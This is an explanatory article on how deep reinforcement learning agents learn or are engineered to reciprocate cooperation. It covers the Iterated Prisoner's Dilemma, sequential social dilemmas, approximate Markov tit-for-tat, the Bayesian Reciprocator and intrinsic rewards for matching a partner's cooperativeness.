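# Learned and Engineered Reciprocity in Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents

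## What is reciprocity, and why do selfish learners rarely find it?

A reciprocal agent cooperates with partners who have cooperated with it and stops cooperating with those who have not. Biologists and game theorists use reciprocity to explain how individuals can cooperate over many meetings even when they gain nothing from a single kind act. It has also become a design goal in deep reinforcement learning, where neural networks improve their behaviour by trial, error and reward. Learning programs set prices and trade, and self-driving cars share roads with strangers. In settings like these, everyone often does better if all hold back a little, but each does better still if only the others do. An agent that always cooperates is easy to exploit, but refusing to cooperate at all forfeits the joint gains.

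Designers can build a reciprocal agent in two broad ways. In engineered reciprocity, a designer writes the response rule, which determines when to reward or punish a partner, even if other parts of the agent are trained. In learned reciprocity, the agent acquires the response rule in training, usually because someone has arranged the rewards, training partners or environment to favour it. Both take extra work, which is necessary because the simplest option, training selfish agents together, mostly ends with nobody cooperating.

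### The Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma

The smallest game in which that happens is the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma (IPD). Two players play many rounds, and in each round they simultaneously choose to cooperate or defect. *Emergent Reciprocity and Team Formation from Randomized Uncertain Social Preferences* (Baker, 2020) trained agents on the following payoffs, shown for the player whose move is on the left.

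| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | 2 | −2 |
| Player defects | 4 | 0 |

With these payoffs, cooperating lowers a player's own score by 2 and raises the partner's by 4. In a single round, a player therefore scores 2 more by defecting, whether the partner cooperates (4 instead of 2) or defects (0 instead of −2). But if both players defect, each gets 0, when each could have had 2 if both had cooperated.

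Repeating a game can change an agent's best move, because its partner may respond to that move in later rounds. How much those rounds count depends on the discount factor, the number by which an agent multiplies a reward for each round of delay. Baker ended each training game with probability 0.1 after every round, which is equivalent to a discount factor of 0.9 and makes the average game ten rounds long.

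A strategy for the repeated game can use the whole history of play, but much of the theory is limited to memory-one strategies, which use only the previous round. A memory-one strategy consists of five probabilities of cooperating, one for the opening move and one for each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round.

| Strategy | Opening | Both cooperated | Only the partner defected | Only the player defected | Both defected |
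|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Always defect | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tit-for-tat | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Generous tit-for-tat | 1 | 1 | ½ | 1 | ½ |
| Grim trigger | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Tit-for-tat cooperates first and then copies the partner's previous move. Anatol Rapoport entered it in the computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran around 1980, and it won. Axelrod attributed its success to four properties. It is nice (it starts by cooperating), clear (a partner can easily work out what it does and adapt), provocable (it retaliates against defection) and forgiving (it cooperates again once the partner does). Eccles, Hughes and colleagues (2019) later adopted these properties as design principles for learning agents in *Learning Reciprocity in Complex Sequential Social Dilemmas*.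 Other strategies have since done better in tournaments. In *Reinforcement learning produces dominant strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Harper, Knight and colleagues (2017) trained strategies against more than 170 opponents, and all of the trained strategies won standard tournaments against that collection. Tit-for-tat is still of interest because of how it changes the partner's incentives.

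When a player knows that its partner plays tit-for-tat and the discount factor is 0.9, steady cooperation earns 2 in every round, worth 2 / (1 − 0.9) = 20 in total. Steady defection earns 4 once and then nothing, for a total of 4. Alternating between defection and cooperation earns 4, −2, 4, −2 and so on, which comes to (4 − 2 × 0.9) / (1 − 0.9²), or about 11.6. No other fixed way of responding to tit-for-tat does better than 20, because the partner's next move depends only on the player's present one. Each act of cooperation lowers the player's reward by 2 now and raises it by 4 in the next round. Cooperating is therefore worthwhile whenever 4 times the discount factor exceeds 2, which gives the threshold of 0.5. At 0.9, the player gives up 2 now for a discounted gain of 3.6.

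Forgiveness also affects these totals. A player who defects once against tit-for-tat and then goes back to cooperating ends with 18.4 instead of 20. Against grim trigger, the same defection lowers the total by 16, because the partner never cooperates again. Tit-for-tat is less forgiving when it plays against itself. If one of two tit-for-tat players defects by accident, they take turns punishing each other from then on and average 1 a round instead of 2. Generous tit-for-tat, which leaves some defections unpunished, exists largely to stop this cycle.

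Most partners are less responsive than tit-for-tat, but the calculation extends to them. Wolfe and Plotkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games*, define a player's degree of reciprocity as the probability of cooperating after the partner cooperated minus the probability of cooperating after the partner defected. Tit-for-tat scores 1. Always cooperate and always defect both score 0, since neither responds to what the partner does. If the partner's degree of reciprocity is r, cooperating raises a player's expected payoff in the next round by only 4r. Over a long game without discounting, cooperating is worthwhile when r exceeds the cost of cooperating divided by the benefit it confers, which is 2/4 = 0.5 for these payoffs. With a discount factor of 0.9, the threshold rises to about 0.56. A selfish player should cooperate with a partner above the threshold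 and defect against one below it. On this account, how often the partner cooperates on average matters very little.

### Two selfish learners

Many deep agents learn by a policy-gradient method. A policy maps what an agent has observed to the probabilities of its actions, and here a neural network computes it. The agent plays a batch of games, and the algorithm compares the reward that followed each action with the reward expected in that situation. It then adjusts the network slightly, making actions that turned out better than expected more likely and those that turned out worse less likely, and repeats the process with another batch. This procedure does not account for the fact that the partner is learning too. An agent that maximises its own reward and treats its partner as a fixed part of the environment is called a naive learner.

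When two naive learners start playing each other, their untrained networks choose roughly at random. Neither player's moves depend much on what the other did in the previous round, so both have a degree of reciprocity near 0. While that lasts, defecting earns 2 more than cooperating in every round, whatever the partner does, and brings no punishment later. The algorithm therefore makes both networks more likely to defect. Once both always defect, a player that tries cooperating earns −2 for that round, and its partner doesn't cooperate in return.

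Selfish learners do develop a little reciprocity as they move toward defection, but Wolfe and Plotkin's equations also show why it comes too late. As long as the partner's degree of reciprocity is below 0.5, a selfish learner gains by cooperating less often, whether the partner has just cooperated or defected. Once defection becomes common, the probability of cooperating after a defection tends to fall faster than the probability of cooperating after cooperation, because there are more defections to respond to. The gap between the two, which is the learner's degree of reciprocity, therefore widens. But it can never be larger than the probability of cooperating after cooperation. If that probability started at 0.5 and has only fallen, neither learner's reciprocity ever exceeds 0.5, and both end up defecting unconditionally.

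Baker trained recurrent networks on the payoffs above with proximal policy optimization, a standard policy-gradient algorithm. On average over ten independent runs, the purely selfish agents converged to mutual defection.

The outcome is different when the partner already reciprocates. Sandholm and Crites (1996), in *Multiagent reinforcement learning in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, made this comparison early on with agents that learned by Q-learning. A Q-learner estimates the expected future reward of each action in each situation (the Q-value). It usually picks the action with the higher estimate and occasionally tries the other. The learners stored these estimates in either lookup tables or recurrent neural networks, and they differed in how much history they received and how long they explored. All of them learned to play optimally against a fixed tit-for-tat partner, but all had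 difficulty against another Q-learner. Sandholm and Crites attributed this difficulty to the fact that the other learner kept changing the environment as it adapted and, unlike tit-for-tat, had no built-in policy that encouraged cooperation. Agents with longer histories, lookup tables and longer exploration did best.

Training only against tit-for-tat gives an agent no reason to learn to retaliate. Cooperating with a tit-for-tat partner always gives up 2 units of payoff and gains 3.6, even when the partner has just defected. The agent therefore does best by always cooperating, and retaliating would only lower its payoff. To learn reciprocity, it also needs partners that it should punish. Baker gives the example of an agent that trains half the time against tit-for-tat and half the time against unconditional defection, and so learns to follow its partner's lead. Two naive learners that have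 both settled into defection never expose each other to that variety.

### When selfish learners do cooperate

Independent learners usually defect, but not always, and theorists have spent the last few years studying the exceptions. Barfuss and Meylahn (2023), in *Intrinsic fluctuations of reinforcement learning promote cooperation*, describe the conditions under which these learners cooperate as contested, with published results on both sides. One factor is memory. Learners that cannot see the previous round cannot respond to it, and earlier work found no equilibrium in which such learners prefer to cooperate. When learners remember one round and rarely explore, exactly three pairs of matching strategies can be stable: always defect; grim trigger; and win-stay, lose-shift. Always defect is stable whatever the payoffs. Tit-for-tat is not on the list because it is not the best reply to itself.

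Of the three, only win-stay, lose-shift sustains cooperation robustly. After an accidental defection, both players defect once and then return to cooperating, whereas two grim-trigger players stop cooperating much more easily than they resume. Barfuss and Meylahn studied pairs of learners with discount factors close to 1. Without sampling noise in the learning process, at most 40 to 50 per cent of random starting points led to win-stay, lose-shift. With the noise, the share rose above 80 per cent, apparently because chance fluctuations dislodge learners from the other two strategies more easily than from win-stay, lose-shift. The ordinary version of the algorithm took on the order of a million rounds to get there.

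Bertrand, Duque and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, proved a related result for self-play, the training of an agent against copies of itself. Their two players share one table of Q-values, which are initially set too high. Both begin by defecting, and the estimate for defection falls towards its true, low value until it drops below the untested estimate for cooperation. Both players then switch to cooperation, and a further fall in the estimate for defection leads them to win-stay, lose-shift. The shared table is important because it makes them switch at the same time, so neither has to cooperate alone.

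With the payoffs in the matrix above, defecting against a win-stay, lose-shift partner is still the better choice. The defector gains 2 at once and loses 2 in the next round, when both defect, after which cooperation resumes. Any discount factor below 1 makes the later loss smaller than the gain. Bertrand and colleagues' general condition for cooperation is that the discount factor must exceed the extra payoff from defecting on a cooperator, divided by the advantage of mutual cooperation over mutual defection. That ratio is 1 here, and it was 0.5 in one of the games that Barfuss and Meylahn simulated.

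Meylahn and Schäfer (2026), in *Equilibrium stability as a driver of cooperation among Q-learners*, instead study learners that never stop exploring, since agents in use will probably go on doing so. These learners keep switching strategies, so the paper looks at the fraction of time they spend on cooperative ones. Its formula for the discount factor at which cooperation begins to dominate is a rule of thumb, but it separated cooperative from uncooperative outcomes well across 13,680 combinations of payoffs and learning settings. For the matrix above, cooperation would need a discount factor of at least 2, which is impossible, so the formula predicts defection.

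The exception among policy-gradient learners involves large populations. Wolfe and Plotkin simulated 2,500 learners, each adjusting its strategy against all the others at once, with the payoffs above divided by four. When everyone learned at the same speed, the population ended in unconditional defection. When speeds varied widely, it ended close to generous tit-for-tat. The slow learners kept their high starting levels of reciprocity while the rest became unforgiving, and enough of them were still reciprocating by then to make cooperation rewarding. This seems a real route to learned reciprocity, but the simulation began with strategies of every kind spread evenly through the population and gave each learner the exact direction of improvement, two advantages that a pair of freshly initialised networks lacks.

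### Games without a button for cooperation

In the IPD, cooperation is a single move that everyone can see. Researchers use Markov games to model situations more like a fishery or a shared road. In these games, several agents act at the same time, their actions change the state of the environment, and each agent collects its own reward. A sequential social dilemma is a Markov game that keeps the incentives of a social dilemma, but cooperating takes many actions over time and space. Three of these dilemmas recur in the literature on reciprocity, and the rules given here are the ones Eccles and colleagues used.

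Coins is the game closest to the Prisoner's Dilemma. Two players, each with a colour, move around a five-by-five grid where coins of both colours appear at random. A player earns 1 point for picking up any coin, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2. An episode lasts 500 steps, and two players who collect only their own colour can expect to earn about 50 points between them. Two equally quick players who pick up every coin they can earn nothing on average, because half the coins they take are the other player's colour, and the 2 points lost on each of those cancel out the 1 point gained on every coin.

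Cleanup is a public goods game in which five agents each see only part of the map. Eating an apple earns a reward of 1. Apples grow more slowly as waste builds up in a river some distance away, and above a certain level of waste they do not grow at all. Each episode of 1,000 steps begins slightly above that level, so no apples grow until someone cleans the river. Cleaning earns nothing, and whoever does it is away from the orchard while the others eat.

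Harvest also has five agents and 1,000 steps, and an apple again gives a reward of 1. Apples grow back faster when more apples remain nearby, and a patch stripped bare never recovers, so agents cooperate by holding back. In both apple games, agents can also fine one another. Selfish learners do well in Harvest at first, then worse as they become more skilled, because they empty the orchard earlier and earlier. Eccles and colleagues measured what fraction of the episode had passed, on average, when an apple was eaten. Perfectly even harvesting would give 0.5, and the selfish agents reached 0.1.

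### The parts of a reciprocator

Tit-for-tat doesn't work in any of these games, because copying a partner's last move isn't reciprocity when that move was a step to the left. A reciprocal agent in a Markov game needs four things that are already built into the IPD.

To reciprocate, an agent needs a measure of how cooperative its partner is. A designer can write this measure by hand. In Coins, Eccles and colleagues counted the wrong-coloured coins a player had recently taken, and in Cleanup, the pieces of waste it had removed. In Harvest they found no clear measure, so they approximated one from the number of apples left around each apple eaten. The measure can also be learned, and they trained a network to estimate how much each of the partner's actions raises or lowers the agent's own future reward.

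The agent also needs to be capable of both kinder and harsher behaviour. For example, it must be able to clean a river before it can threaten to stop. Agents nearly always learn these behaviours through training, because nobody wants to program them step by step.

The response rule links the agent's measure of its partner's cooperativeness to its own repertoire of behaviors. Approximate Markov tit-for-tat, a hand-built agent, uses a fixed rule to switch between a cooperative and a selfish policy, both learned beforehand. Eccles and colleagues trained their agents to vary their cooperativeness by degree to match the partner's.

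Finally, the agent needs a reason to follow the rule. A program written to follow it does so automatically, but a learning agent will punish or forgive only if that increases its reward. The designer may therefore add an intrinsic reward for reciprocal behavior, or instead change the training environment until conditional cooperation earns the most under the game's own rewards. Baker's method takes the second approach by randomizing how much agents share in one another's rewards during training.

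Each part can come from a designer or from training, so "engineered" and "learned" are two ends of a range. Approximate Markov tit-for-tat has a learned repertoire and a hand-written rule. Eccles and colleagues' agents can also learn the measure, but a designer wrote the goal of matching their partners into the reward. Baker's agents are nearer the learned end because their reward has no term for how the partner has behaved, though someone still had to design their training conditions.

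### Partner contrast

Playing an agent against a copy of itself cannot show whether it reciprocates, because two tit-for-tat players cooperate in every round, and so do two players that always cooperate. To distinguish these cases, Baker had each trained agent play ten rounds against a partner that always defects and ten against one that always cooperates, then compared the numbers of defections. Partner contrast is how much more often an agent defects against the unconditional defector than against the unconditional cooperator.

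Tit-for-tat defects nine times in ten rounds against a partner that always defects and never against one that always cooperates, a difference of nine rounds in ten. An agent that always cooperates scores 0 because it treats both partners alike, but so does an agent that always defects. The score is therefore best read alongside the agent's record in self-play, where the first agent always cooperates and the second always defects. In one of his comparisons, Baker set a low bar for reciprocity, counting a policy as reciprocal if it defected at least one more time against the defector than against the cooperator.

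Different rules can produce the same high contrast. Grim trigger also scores nine in ten, because neither test partner ever changes its behaviour and so the agent never has occasion to forgive. Win-stay, lose-shift scores five, because it returns to cooperation after every round of mutual defection. But if it defects by mistake in the second round against the unconditional cooperator, it counts the result as a win and keeps defecting to the end, which lowers its contrast to minus four.

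## How does a hand-built reciprocal agent work in a complex game?

Approximate Markov tit-for-tat (amTFT) uses a hand-written rule to switch between two learned policies. Lerer and Peysakhovich (2018), in *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning*, designed it to practise a game for as long as it needs but then play only once with an unknown partner. Because it cannot retaliate in a later game, the agent has to detect defection and respond during play.

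### Two policies and a running debit

Before playing with other agents, amTFT trains two policies by self-play: a selfish one, for which each copy of the agent receives only its own reward, and a cooperative one, for which each copy receives the sum of both players' rewards. In Coins, the selfish agents learned to pick up every coin, and the cooperative agents learned to take only coins of their own colour. In theory, cooperative training is also more reliable than selfish training, which may never converge. Two agents with the same reward are equivalent to a single agent controlling both players, so the usual convergence guarantees for reinforcement learning apply.

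On its own, the cooperative policy is easy to exploit. amTFT plays it by default but checks each of the partner's actions against what the cooperative policy would have done in the partner's place. If the two differ, amTFT estimates how much the partner gained from the deviation:

gain = Q(state, action taken) − Q(state, action prescribed)

Here Q is the partner's expected future reward if both players cooperate from the next step on. amTFT estimates Q by simulating many copies of the game from the current state. Half begin with the partner's actual action and half with the prescribed one, and both players then follow the cooperative policies. The gain is the partner's average reward after the actual action minus its average reward after the prescribed one.

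The agent adds up these gains in a running debit and cooperates while the debit is below a threshold. Once the debit passes the threshold, the agent resets it to zero, plays the selfish policy for k steps and then cooperates again. It chooses k so that the partner's loss from the punishment exceeds α times the partner's gain, where the designer sets α above 1.

amTFT can tolerate partners with different habits because its debit is based on reward rather than actions. For example, two well-trained cooperators may take different routes to the same coin. A rule that compared actions would treat every unexpected step as a defection, but a detour that gains the partner nothing adds nothing to amTFT's debit on average.

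### A worked example

In the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma from the previous section, with a discount factor of 0.9, an α of 1.5 and a threshold of zero, steady mutual cooperation is worth 20 to the partner. Defecting once would be worth 4 + 0.9 × 20 = 22 if both players then cooperated, so the partner would gain 2. The punishment must therefore cost the partner more than 1.5 × 2 = 3. The first punished round costs it 2, because it earns 0 instead of 2, so one round is not enough. A second round adds a discounted 1.8, which brings the loss to 3.8, so the punishment lasts two rounds (k = 2).

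With this punishment, a partner ends with about 18.6 if it defects once and then cooperates as soon as amTFT does, compared with 20 if it never defects. If amTFT punished for only one round, the partner would end with 20.2 and so gain from defecting.

Against a partner that always defects, this agent cooperates in rounds 1, 4, 7 and 10 and defects in the other six. Its partner contrast over ten rounds is six in ten, compared with nine in ten for tit-for-tat. The defector keeps collecting 4 points every third round until the game ends. A larger α makes these gains less frequent, and Lerer and Peysakhovich suggest raising it after each punishment. But longer punishments also do more damage when the agent has mistaken an innocent move for a defection. The threshold involves a similar tradeoff, since a high one makes errors in the estimates less likely to trigger punishment but lets more defection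 go unpunished.

Unlike tit-for-tat, amTFT resumes cooperation after k steps of punishment no matter what the partner does during them, so the partner has no reason to cooperate until the punishment ends.

Even with a fixed term of punishment, two copies of the agent can end up punishing each other repeatedly. Suppose one copy defects by accident and the other punishes it for two rounds. The first copy is still cooperating when the punishment begins, so it counts the punishment as a new deviation and starts its own one round later. With a threshold of zero, the two fall into a three-round cycle in which each earns −2, 0 and 4. That averages two thirds of a point per round, compared with 1 point for two tit-for-tat players after the same accident. A threshold above 2 would keep the accident from triggering punishment, but it would also let any partner defect once unpunished.

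### What the theorem guarantees

Lerer and Peysakhovich prove that amTFT gives a partner an incentive to cooperate when its policies and values are exact and there is no noise. Let d* be the largest gain that a single deviation can bring anywhere in the game. The theorem requires that, from every state, permanent mutual cooperation is worth more to the partner than permanent mutual selfishness by at least d* divided by the discount factor. A partner that knows exactly how amTFT works then earns the most by cooperating whenever amTFT cooperates and playing selfishly whenever amTFT punishes. For the Prisoner's Dilemma above, the condition holds when the discount factor is greater than 0.5, the same threshold as for tit-for-tat.

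The proof uses the standard result that if a player can't gain from a single deviation at any point, they can't gain from a longer plan of deviations either. A single deviation gains the player at most d*, and under the theorem's condition, some length of punishment always makes them lose more than that.

Two assumptions about the game matter in practice. First, any cooperative policy for one player must work with any cooperative policy for the other, and the players must always divide the total payoff in the same way. Second, during a punishment, the partner must not be able to do better than playing selfishly too. If it has a better reply, amTFT overestimates how much its punishments reduce the partner's payoff. Lerer and Peysakhovich suggest that a designer could then train another agent to find the partner's best reply and use that to set k.

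### Three tests, two games and a learning partner

To compare strategies, Lerer and Peysakhovich defined three scores. Call the strategy under test X.

- SelfMatch is the reward that X earns when it plays against another X.
- Safety is the reward that X earns against the selfish policy, minus what the selfish policy earns against itself. A large negative number means that defectors can exploit X.
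- IncentC is what a partner earns against X by cooperating, minus what it earns by playing selfishly. If it is positive, cooperating with X pays.

Of the three metrics, IncentC most closely matches the argument for tit-for-tat because it measures the partner's incentives. Partner contrast measures X's behaviour, and a strategy could respond to its partner without responding strongly enough to make cooperation worthwhile.

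The strategies played Coins and the Pong Player's Dilemma, a version of the Atari game in which the player who scores gets a reward of 1 and the other player gets -2. The Pong agents learned from screen pixels. With selfish training they learned to compete for points, and with cooperative training they learned to hit the ball gently back and forth so that nobody scored. The strategies also included a grim trigger, which switches permanently to the selfish policy as soon as the partner's action differs from the prescribed one. Each pair of strategies played 1,000 games.

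| Strategy | Coins: SelfMatch | Coins: Safety | Coins: IncentC | Pong: SelfMatch | Pong: Safety | Pong: IncentC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative policy | 68 | −58 | −41 | −1 | −18 | −14 |
| Selfish policy | 2 | 0 | −58 | −7 | 0 | −19 |
| amTFT | 63 | −16 | 33 | −2 | −1 | 2.5 |
| Grim trigger | 2 | 0 | −59 | −7 | 0 | −18 |

In Coins, two amTFT agents did nearly as well together as two unconditional cooperators, and amTFT lost far less to a defector than an unconditional cooperator did. A partner earned 65 by cooperating with amTFT and 32 by playing selfishly. The grim trigger almost always ended up defecting, even against another grim trigger, because it treated harmless differences in play as defection. This failure is good evidence for measuring deviations by their value.

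The evidence from Pong is weaker than it looks in the table. The rewards Lerer and Peysakhovich also reported for each pairing of strategies imply that amTFT has a Safety of −4 and an IncentC of 0, while the table lists −1 and 2.5. Rounding can't explain differences that large. If the pairing rewards are right, amTFT still cooperated with itself and limited its losses against defectors, but a partner gained nothing by cooperating with it.

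All of these partners followed fixed policies. In a further experiment, an untrained selfish agent learned Coins against a partner whose strategy never changed. It learned to grab every coin against the cooperative policy and, more slowly, against the selfish policy. Against amTFT it learned to cooperate, and both players earned more than in the other pairings. This is a harder test than IncentC because the learner could have found a way to cheat that the selfish policy did not use. Lerer and Peysakhovich tried the same experiment in Pong, but there the learner had to give more weight to distant rewards, and their training algorithm became unstable.

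### Answering by degrees

amTFT either cooperates or punishes, with nothing in between. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Cooperation in Sequential Prisoner's Dilemmas*, designed an agent that can also cooperate partially. They too trained a cooperative and a selfish policy, in this case by varying how much weight an agent's reward gave to the other player's. They then blended the two by averaging their action probabilities. If the cooperative policy would take a certain step with probability 0.1 and the selfish policy with probability 0.9, an agent with a cooperation degree of 0.25 takes it with probability 0.7. Training two policies thus yields a whole range of behaviour.

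Wang and colleagues trained a recurrent neural network to measure the partner's cooperation degree from recorded sequences of play, labelled 1 if the player was following the cooperative policy and 0 if the selfish one. The training data contained no intermediate cases, but when they tested the network on blended policies, its output rose almost linearly with the true degree, and they could correct it with a fitted line.

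The agent chooses its response with a hand-written formula, which moves its own cooperation degree towards its latest estimate of the partner's degree and adds a small bonus, called the reciprocation level. Suppose the bonus is 0.1, the estimates are perfect and the agent adjusts fully at each update. Two such agents that start by defecting will raise their cooperation degrees to 0.1, then 0.2, and so on, until they cooperate fully. Against a partner that always defects, the agent stays at 0.1, so it loses little by cooperating.

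Wang and colleagues tested the design in two games. In Fruit Gathering, players collect apples and can fire a beam that temporarily removes a rival from the map, and cooperating means rarely firing it. In Apple-Pear, each player prefers a different fruit, and cooperating means leaving the other fruit alone. Two of their agents reached full cooperation in both games from all four combinations of cooperative and selfish starting policies. They took longer in Fruit Gathering, where the beam was the main clue to a player's intentions. In Apple-Pear, even a selfish player often takes its preferred fruit first, which looks cooperative.

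They also had the agent play against a partner that switched between the cooperative and selfish policies without warning. The agent earned more than it would have by always cooperating, and the two players together earned more than they would have if the agent had always defected. Its estimates became less accurate when the partner switched quickly, because the partner could change again before the agent had caught up. These comparisons are modest benchmarks and, unlike IncentC, they don't measure whether the partner would have done better by cooperating. The partner also switched between the same two kinds of policy that had supplied the network's training data.

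### Inferring what the partner values

amTFT and Wang and colleagues' agent both judge a partner by its conduct. A justified punishment can look just like an unprovoked defection, which is how two copies of amTFT can end up in a feud. The Bayesian Reciprocator, which Kleiman-Weiner, Vientós and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind*, instead tries to infer the motive behind an action. It assigns probabilities to a list of types that the partner might be. A selfish type values only its own payoff, an altruistic type values everyone's payoff equally, and a reciprocator follows the same rule as the agent itself. The agent then chooses the action with the highest value of

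own payoff + p × partner's payoff

where p is the probability that the partner is also a reciprocator. With more players, the formula adds a term for each. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues set p to 0.5 at the start and divided the rest equally among the other types.

In one illustration, two players, Alice and Bob, take turns deciding whether to pay 1 so that the other receives 3. A reciprocator pays if 3p is greater than 1, that is, if p is above one third. Because p starts at 0.5, a reciprocator pays at first. Suppose both players are reciprocators and players choose the wrong action 5 per cent of the time. If Bob mistakenly keeps his money on the first turn, Bayes' rule lowers Alice's p for him from 0.5 to about 0.09, since a selfish player would nearly always keep it and the other types would do so only by mistake, so Alice keeps hers too.

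Bob considers the history when he interprets Alice's move. A reciprocator in her position would also have kept her money, because of what Bob had just done, so his p for her rises to about 0.66. If he ignored the history, his p would also drop to 0.09 and the two would stop cooperating. Instead, he pays on his next turn, which brings Alice's p for him back to 0.5, and she starts paying again. The pair recovers from Bob's mistake without a separate rule for forgiveness.

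To reason like this, Bob needs to know what Alice believes about him, which depends on what she thinks he believes about her, and so on without end. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues avoid this regress by assuming that both players know they have seen the same events. Alice's beliefs about Bob are then the ones an outside observer would form from those events, so Bob can calculate them directly.

A drawback of the formula is that it gives weight only to the payoffs of other reciprocators, so the agent stops making sacrifices for a partner once it is nearly certain that the partner is an unconditional altruist. Reaching that certainty can take many rounds, because altruists and reciprocators behave alike at first. amTFT would keep cooperating with the altruist.

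Because the agent reasons about payoffs, nobody has to tell it which action counts as cooperation. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues tested this with a program that generates a new decision every time, varying the options, their costs and benefits, and the number of players (two or three). They simulated populations of ten in which players tended to copy the more successful types. Reciprocators became the most common type once pairs met for three or more decisions. With nine decisions per pair, they remained the most common as long as players chose the wrong action less than 30 per cent of the time. The agent coped less well with errors of perception. In populations where each pair met only once but everyone watched everyone else, selfish players took over when observers misperceived 7.5 per cent or more of the actions, because the observers no longer saw the same history.

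In the IPD, the same agent competed with tit-for-tat, generous tit-for-tat, win-stay lose-shift and several other fixed strategies. It was the most common type under nearly all the conditions tested, and it kept cooperating at error rates two to three times as high as those at which the fixed strategies broke down. However, the agent's list of possible types included the types in the competition, so the results do not show how it would treat a partner whose type was not on the list.

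The three designs divide the four parts of a reciprocator between designer and training as follows.

| Design | Measure of the partner | Repertoire | Response rule | Reason to follow the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| amTFT | Calculated by simulation, using learned policies | Learned | Hand-written | Programmed |
| Wang and colleagues' agent | Learned | Two learned policies, blended by a formula | Hand-written | Programmed |
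| Bayesian Reciprocator | Calculated by Bayes' rule from a hand-written list of types | Supplied by the game as a list of options | Hand-written | Built into the hand-written utility formula |

The Bayesian Reciprocator has no trained parts. It updates its probabilities during play using a fixed method. It can work without training because each decision in these tests had a short list of options with known payoffs. To play Coins, it would also need a way to plan or learn sequences of moves.

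### What the designer must know in advance

Anyone can read a hand-written rule, but its designer has to supply a good deal of knowledge. amTFT needs the partner's reward function, both to train the cooperative policy and to calculate the debit during play. Supplying that function is easy in Coins, where the rules specify what each coin is worth to each player. It would be much harder in a negotiation between two companies that don't want to reveal what a deal is worth to them.

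amTFT also needs to observe the partner's actions and to have a simulator that can start from the current state of the game. Without one, it must rely on a network that estimates Q. Lerer and Peysakhovich found such a network difficult to train, because small biases build up in the debit over many steps and because the network has to be accurate about actions that cooperative players never take. In Coins, two cooperators never pick up each other's coins, so their games contain no evidence of what doing so is worth. They got a usable network only after an additional stage of training in which one player mixed cooperative, selfish and random behaviour, and it still did not work as well as simulation. Consequentialist conditional cooperation, from Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017), in *Consequentialist Conditional Cooperation in Social Dilemmas with Imperfect Information*, avoids the problem by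 cooperating as long as the agent's own reward stays above a threshold, though defectors can exploit it in short games where rewards depend heavily on luck.

Even with a perfect simulator, the designer has to decide what cooperation means. Maximising the total reward is a natural choice when the players are in similar positions, but not always when their positions differ. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) describes a game in which two players each choose B or S and earn nothing unless their choices match. They get 4 and 1 if both choose B, and 2 each if both choose S. B therefore gives the higher total, while S is better for the worse-off player. If an agent trained to maximise the total plays one trained to protect the worse-off player, the first will insist on B and the second on S, so both will earn nothing even though neither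 is trying to exploit the other.

Stastny and colleagues also built a version of Coins with this problem. The players earn the most in total by always collecting certain coins together, but one player benefits more from this than the other. An agent whose objective includes equality would let the disadvantaged player occasionally take an extra coin for itself. An amTFT agent trained to maximize the total would add each of those coins to the debit and eventually punish the player for taking them.

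As a remedy, they propose a version of amTFT that accepts several standards of fairness and looks for one that its partner also accepts. It cooperated significantly more often in their experiments. However, a partner can exploit this flexibility by holding out for whichever acceptable standard favours it most. An agent that accepts fewer standards is harder to exploit in this way but more likely to fail to reach agreement.

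Tit-for-tat also assumes that the player who receives help can return it. Le Gléau, Lemlouma and colleagues (2022), in *Tackling Asymmetric and Circular Sequential Social Dilemmas with Reinforcement Learning*, studied four agents arranged in a circle, where each can help only the next. An agent using ordinary tit-for-tat soon stops helping, because the neighbour it helps can never repay it. Their graph-based tit-for-tat tracks who can help whom and who is currently doing so, looks for cycles that lead back to the agent, and helps the next agent in the cycle as long as help keeps flowing round it. In the circular game, four of these agents together earned 65.3 points per 100 steps, compared with 5.8 for agents using ordinary tit-for-tat. An agent playing with three of them gained 18.8 points by cooperating instead of defecting, but lost 18.0 by doing so with three ordinary tit-for-tat agents.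 Results were much worse when the agents had to work out who was cooperating. In a separate comparison, having to detect cooperation changed a 14.5-point incentive to cooperate into a 16.0-point penalty and left the agents almost as exploitable as unconditional cooperators. The number of policies to train also grows exponentially with the number of agents.

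## What happens when an agent is rewarded for matching its partner's cooperativeness?

An amTFT agent follows a punishment rule that its designer wrote out in full. A designer can instead specify only the goal, which is to be about as cooperative as the partner, and let the agent learn how to reach it. Eccles and colleagues did this with an intrinsic reward that is highest when an agent and its partner have recently been equally cooperative. The agent then has to learn, for example, when to walk to the river and when to stay in the orchard.

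### Innovators and imitators

The experiments involve two kinds of agents. Innovators are naive learners that receive only the game's rewards. Imitators also receive the intrinsic reward for matching the innovator. Both learn at the same time with the same policy-gradient algorithm. Coins has one innovator and one imitator. Cleanup and Harvest have one innovator and four imitators, and each imitator compares itself only with the innovator.

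The imitators are there to change what the innovator learns. In Coins, the innovator earns 1 when it takes one of the imitator's coins and loses 2 when the imitator takes one of the innovator's. Ignoring discounting and the competition for coins, the innovator does better by leaving the imitator's coins alone if the imitator retaliates for more than half of the thefts. In the larger groups, the innovator has even more to gain from setting a good example. If it removes one piece of waste from the river and all four imitators do the same, the group removes five pieces while the innovator does the work of removing only one.

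The imitators must respond within the same episode. If an imitator copied the innovator's average behaviour over many episodes, the innovator's actions in the current episode would not change how the imitator behaved in it, so the innovator would have no reason to cooperate.

### Scoring and matching

Each player has a niceness score, calculated from what it has done so far in the episode. At every step, the imitator receives

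intrinsic reward = −(imitator's niceness − innovator's niceness)²

In the simpler version, called metric matching, a designer decides which actions affect the score. In Coins, a player scores −1 for taking a coin of the other player's colour and 0 for anything else. Older actions count for less, because the total shrinks by a constant factor at every step.

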